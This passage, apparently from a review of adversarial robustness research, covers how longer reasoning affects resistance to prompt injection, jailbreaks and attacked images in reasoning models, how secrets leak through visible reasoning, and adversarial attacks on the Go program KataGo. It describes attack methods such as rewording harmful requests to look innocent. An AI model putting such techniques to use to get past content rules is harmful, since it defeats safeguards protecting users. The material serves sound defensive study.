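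The tenfold difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that something other than general ability matters a great deal, since both were among the leading models of mid-2026. But none of these reports gives the number of parameters or the amount of adversarial training, so they can't show whether size, data or method produced the improvements.

### Computation spent while answering

The computation in all these scaling laws goes into finding a robust network. A model also uses computation to produce each answer, and the amount can differ enormously from the amount needed to find the network. In the pseudorandom-generator task, for example, the robust rule is easy to write down but infeasible to apply. Many recent language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so researchers can vary the computation used for each answer without changing the network.

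Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, did this with two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarially training them for the tasks studied. In some tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker might want it to answer 42, or to give the right answer plus one. In others, the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained injected instructions.

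When the attacker's effort was fixed, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. It sometimes rose first, because a model that reasons very little may be unable to follow the attacker's instructions. More reasoning also helped in most tests against attacks that used gradients to optimise part of the model's internal input, but strong enough ones still succeeded.

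Forty people also tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. Each average is based on only 20 successful attacks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

More reasoning helped little on requests where the rules are unclear. An automated attacker soon learned to reword a harmful request until its purpose looked innocent, and answering the reworded request might not break any rule. It is then no longer clear that the model made a mistake, as with an image attack that changes the true label.

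Reasoning also helped much less against altered images. Zaremba and colleagues used pictures that earlier researchers had altered by up to 16/255 to fool a different model. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, point out that these attacks succeeded 46% of the time against a version of o1 that accepts images, and still 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown.

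As an explanation, McDonald and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model apply its instructions only if the model represents the attacked input accurately enough. If its training included nothing like that input, further reasoning starts from a false description of the picture.

They tested this on three related models that answer questions about images. One had no adversarial training, one had a little and one had a lot. Each picture contained written text that the attacker wanted the model to repeat, and PGD altered the picture to make that more likely. The researchers then added an instruction to ignore any text in the image. The table shows the attacker's loss after 300 steps, where a higher loss means that the attacker is further from succeeding:

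| Adversarial training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Some | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction made a large difference only for the model with extensive adversarial training. These figures are averages of two runs, and the models may differ in other ways, but two other results fit this pattern. When McDonald and colleagues weakened the attacks, extra computation began to help the less robust models too. After they trained the image-processing part of a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model to resist attacks, longer reasoning improved its accuracy on attacked pictures much more than it had before that training.

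On this account, computation at answering time adds to the robustness a network gained in training but can't replace it. Zaremba and colleagues' good results on text are consistent with this, because an injected sentence is still ordinary language, and the models were trained on enormous amounts of it.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied each model's reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With the longest reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from 35%, and kept a secret from attackers about 80% of the time, up from 60%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

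These figures cover only the final answer. If an attacker can also read the reasoning, longer reasoning can increase the risk. Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself for unsafe or injected content and found that the share of safe cases for one 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000. Each extra token adds another chance of a leak. If each token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a secret, the risk would be about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000.

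How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A password that appears in visible reasoning is leaked even if the final answer leaves it out. But mentioning an injected instruction is harmless if the model then ignores it. Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove all the risk, because some models use tools while they reason and could take a harmful action before they answer.

### Go programs and unlimited data

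Go programs learn mostly by playing against themselves (self-play). They can produce as many labelled examples as computing time allows, since the rules determine who won each game. If vulnerability came only from too few training examples, these programs should be among the hardest to fool.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues published an attack that beat it in 97% of games. The attacker is a separate program trained only to defeat KataGo, and it plays so badly otherwise that amateurs can beat it. It gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe until the attacker captures it. People can easily learn to see the danger. Like an adversarial example, the attack exploits rare errors in an otherwise excellent system, though it isn't one in the strict sense, because the attacker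 chooses legal moves rather than making a small change to an input.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Chosen positions.** KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions based on the attack.
- **Repeated adversarial training.** Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds.
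- **A different network.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer and trained it from scratch by self-play.

The first two defences worked well against the attacks used in training. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against each defended program. In the table, "search" is the number of steps the defended program takes to examine possible continuations before each move. KataGo is already superhuman at about 64 steps.

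| Defence | Attacker | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Chosen positions, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
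| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

By May 2024, KataGo's training included positions from both attacks that had beaten the December version, but another variant of the ring attack still won more than half of its games. People see only subtle differences between these variants and find them all about equally easy to defend against. KataGo apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning what makes rings dangerous in general.

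Extra search is the Go equivalent of extra reasoning, and its benefit varied just as much. The separately trained attacker in the table won 81% of games when the defended program used 512 search steps, but only 4% at 4,096. Other attackers still won about half or more of their games at 65,536 steps.

The attacks also took little computation. Training the separate attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it beat, and the attack without a ring took 6%. Defending against any one known attack took even less. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. A faster way to find varied attacks might therefore make this defence much more effective.

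These results show that a huge amount of data isn't enough if it lacks the right examples. Self-play resembles adversarial training because the program always faces an opponent trying to win. But the opponent is a copy of the program and misjudges the same positions, so nothing leads it to steer the game towards them. Billions more such games could leave those misjudgments uncorrected.

For this reason, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. Their evidence is indirect. They found the same weakness in two kinds of network and in several other Go programs, but they didn't train a program without self-play to see whether the weakness disappeared. They also don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would resist the attack. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy, which would change the content of the games rather than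 their number.
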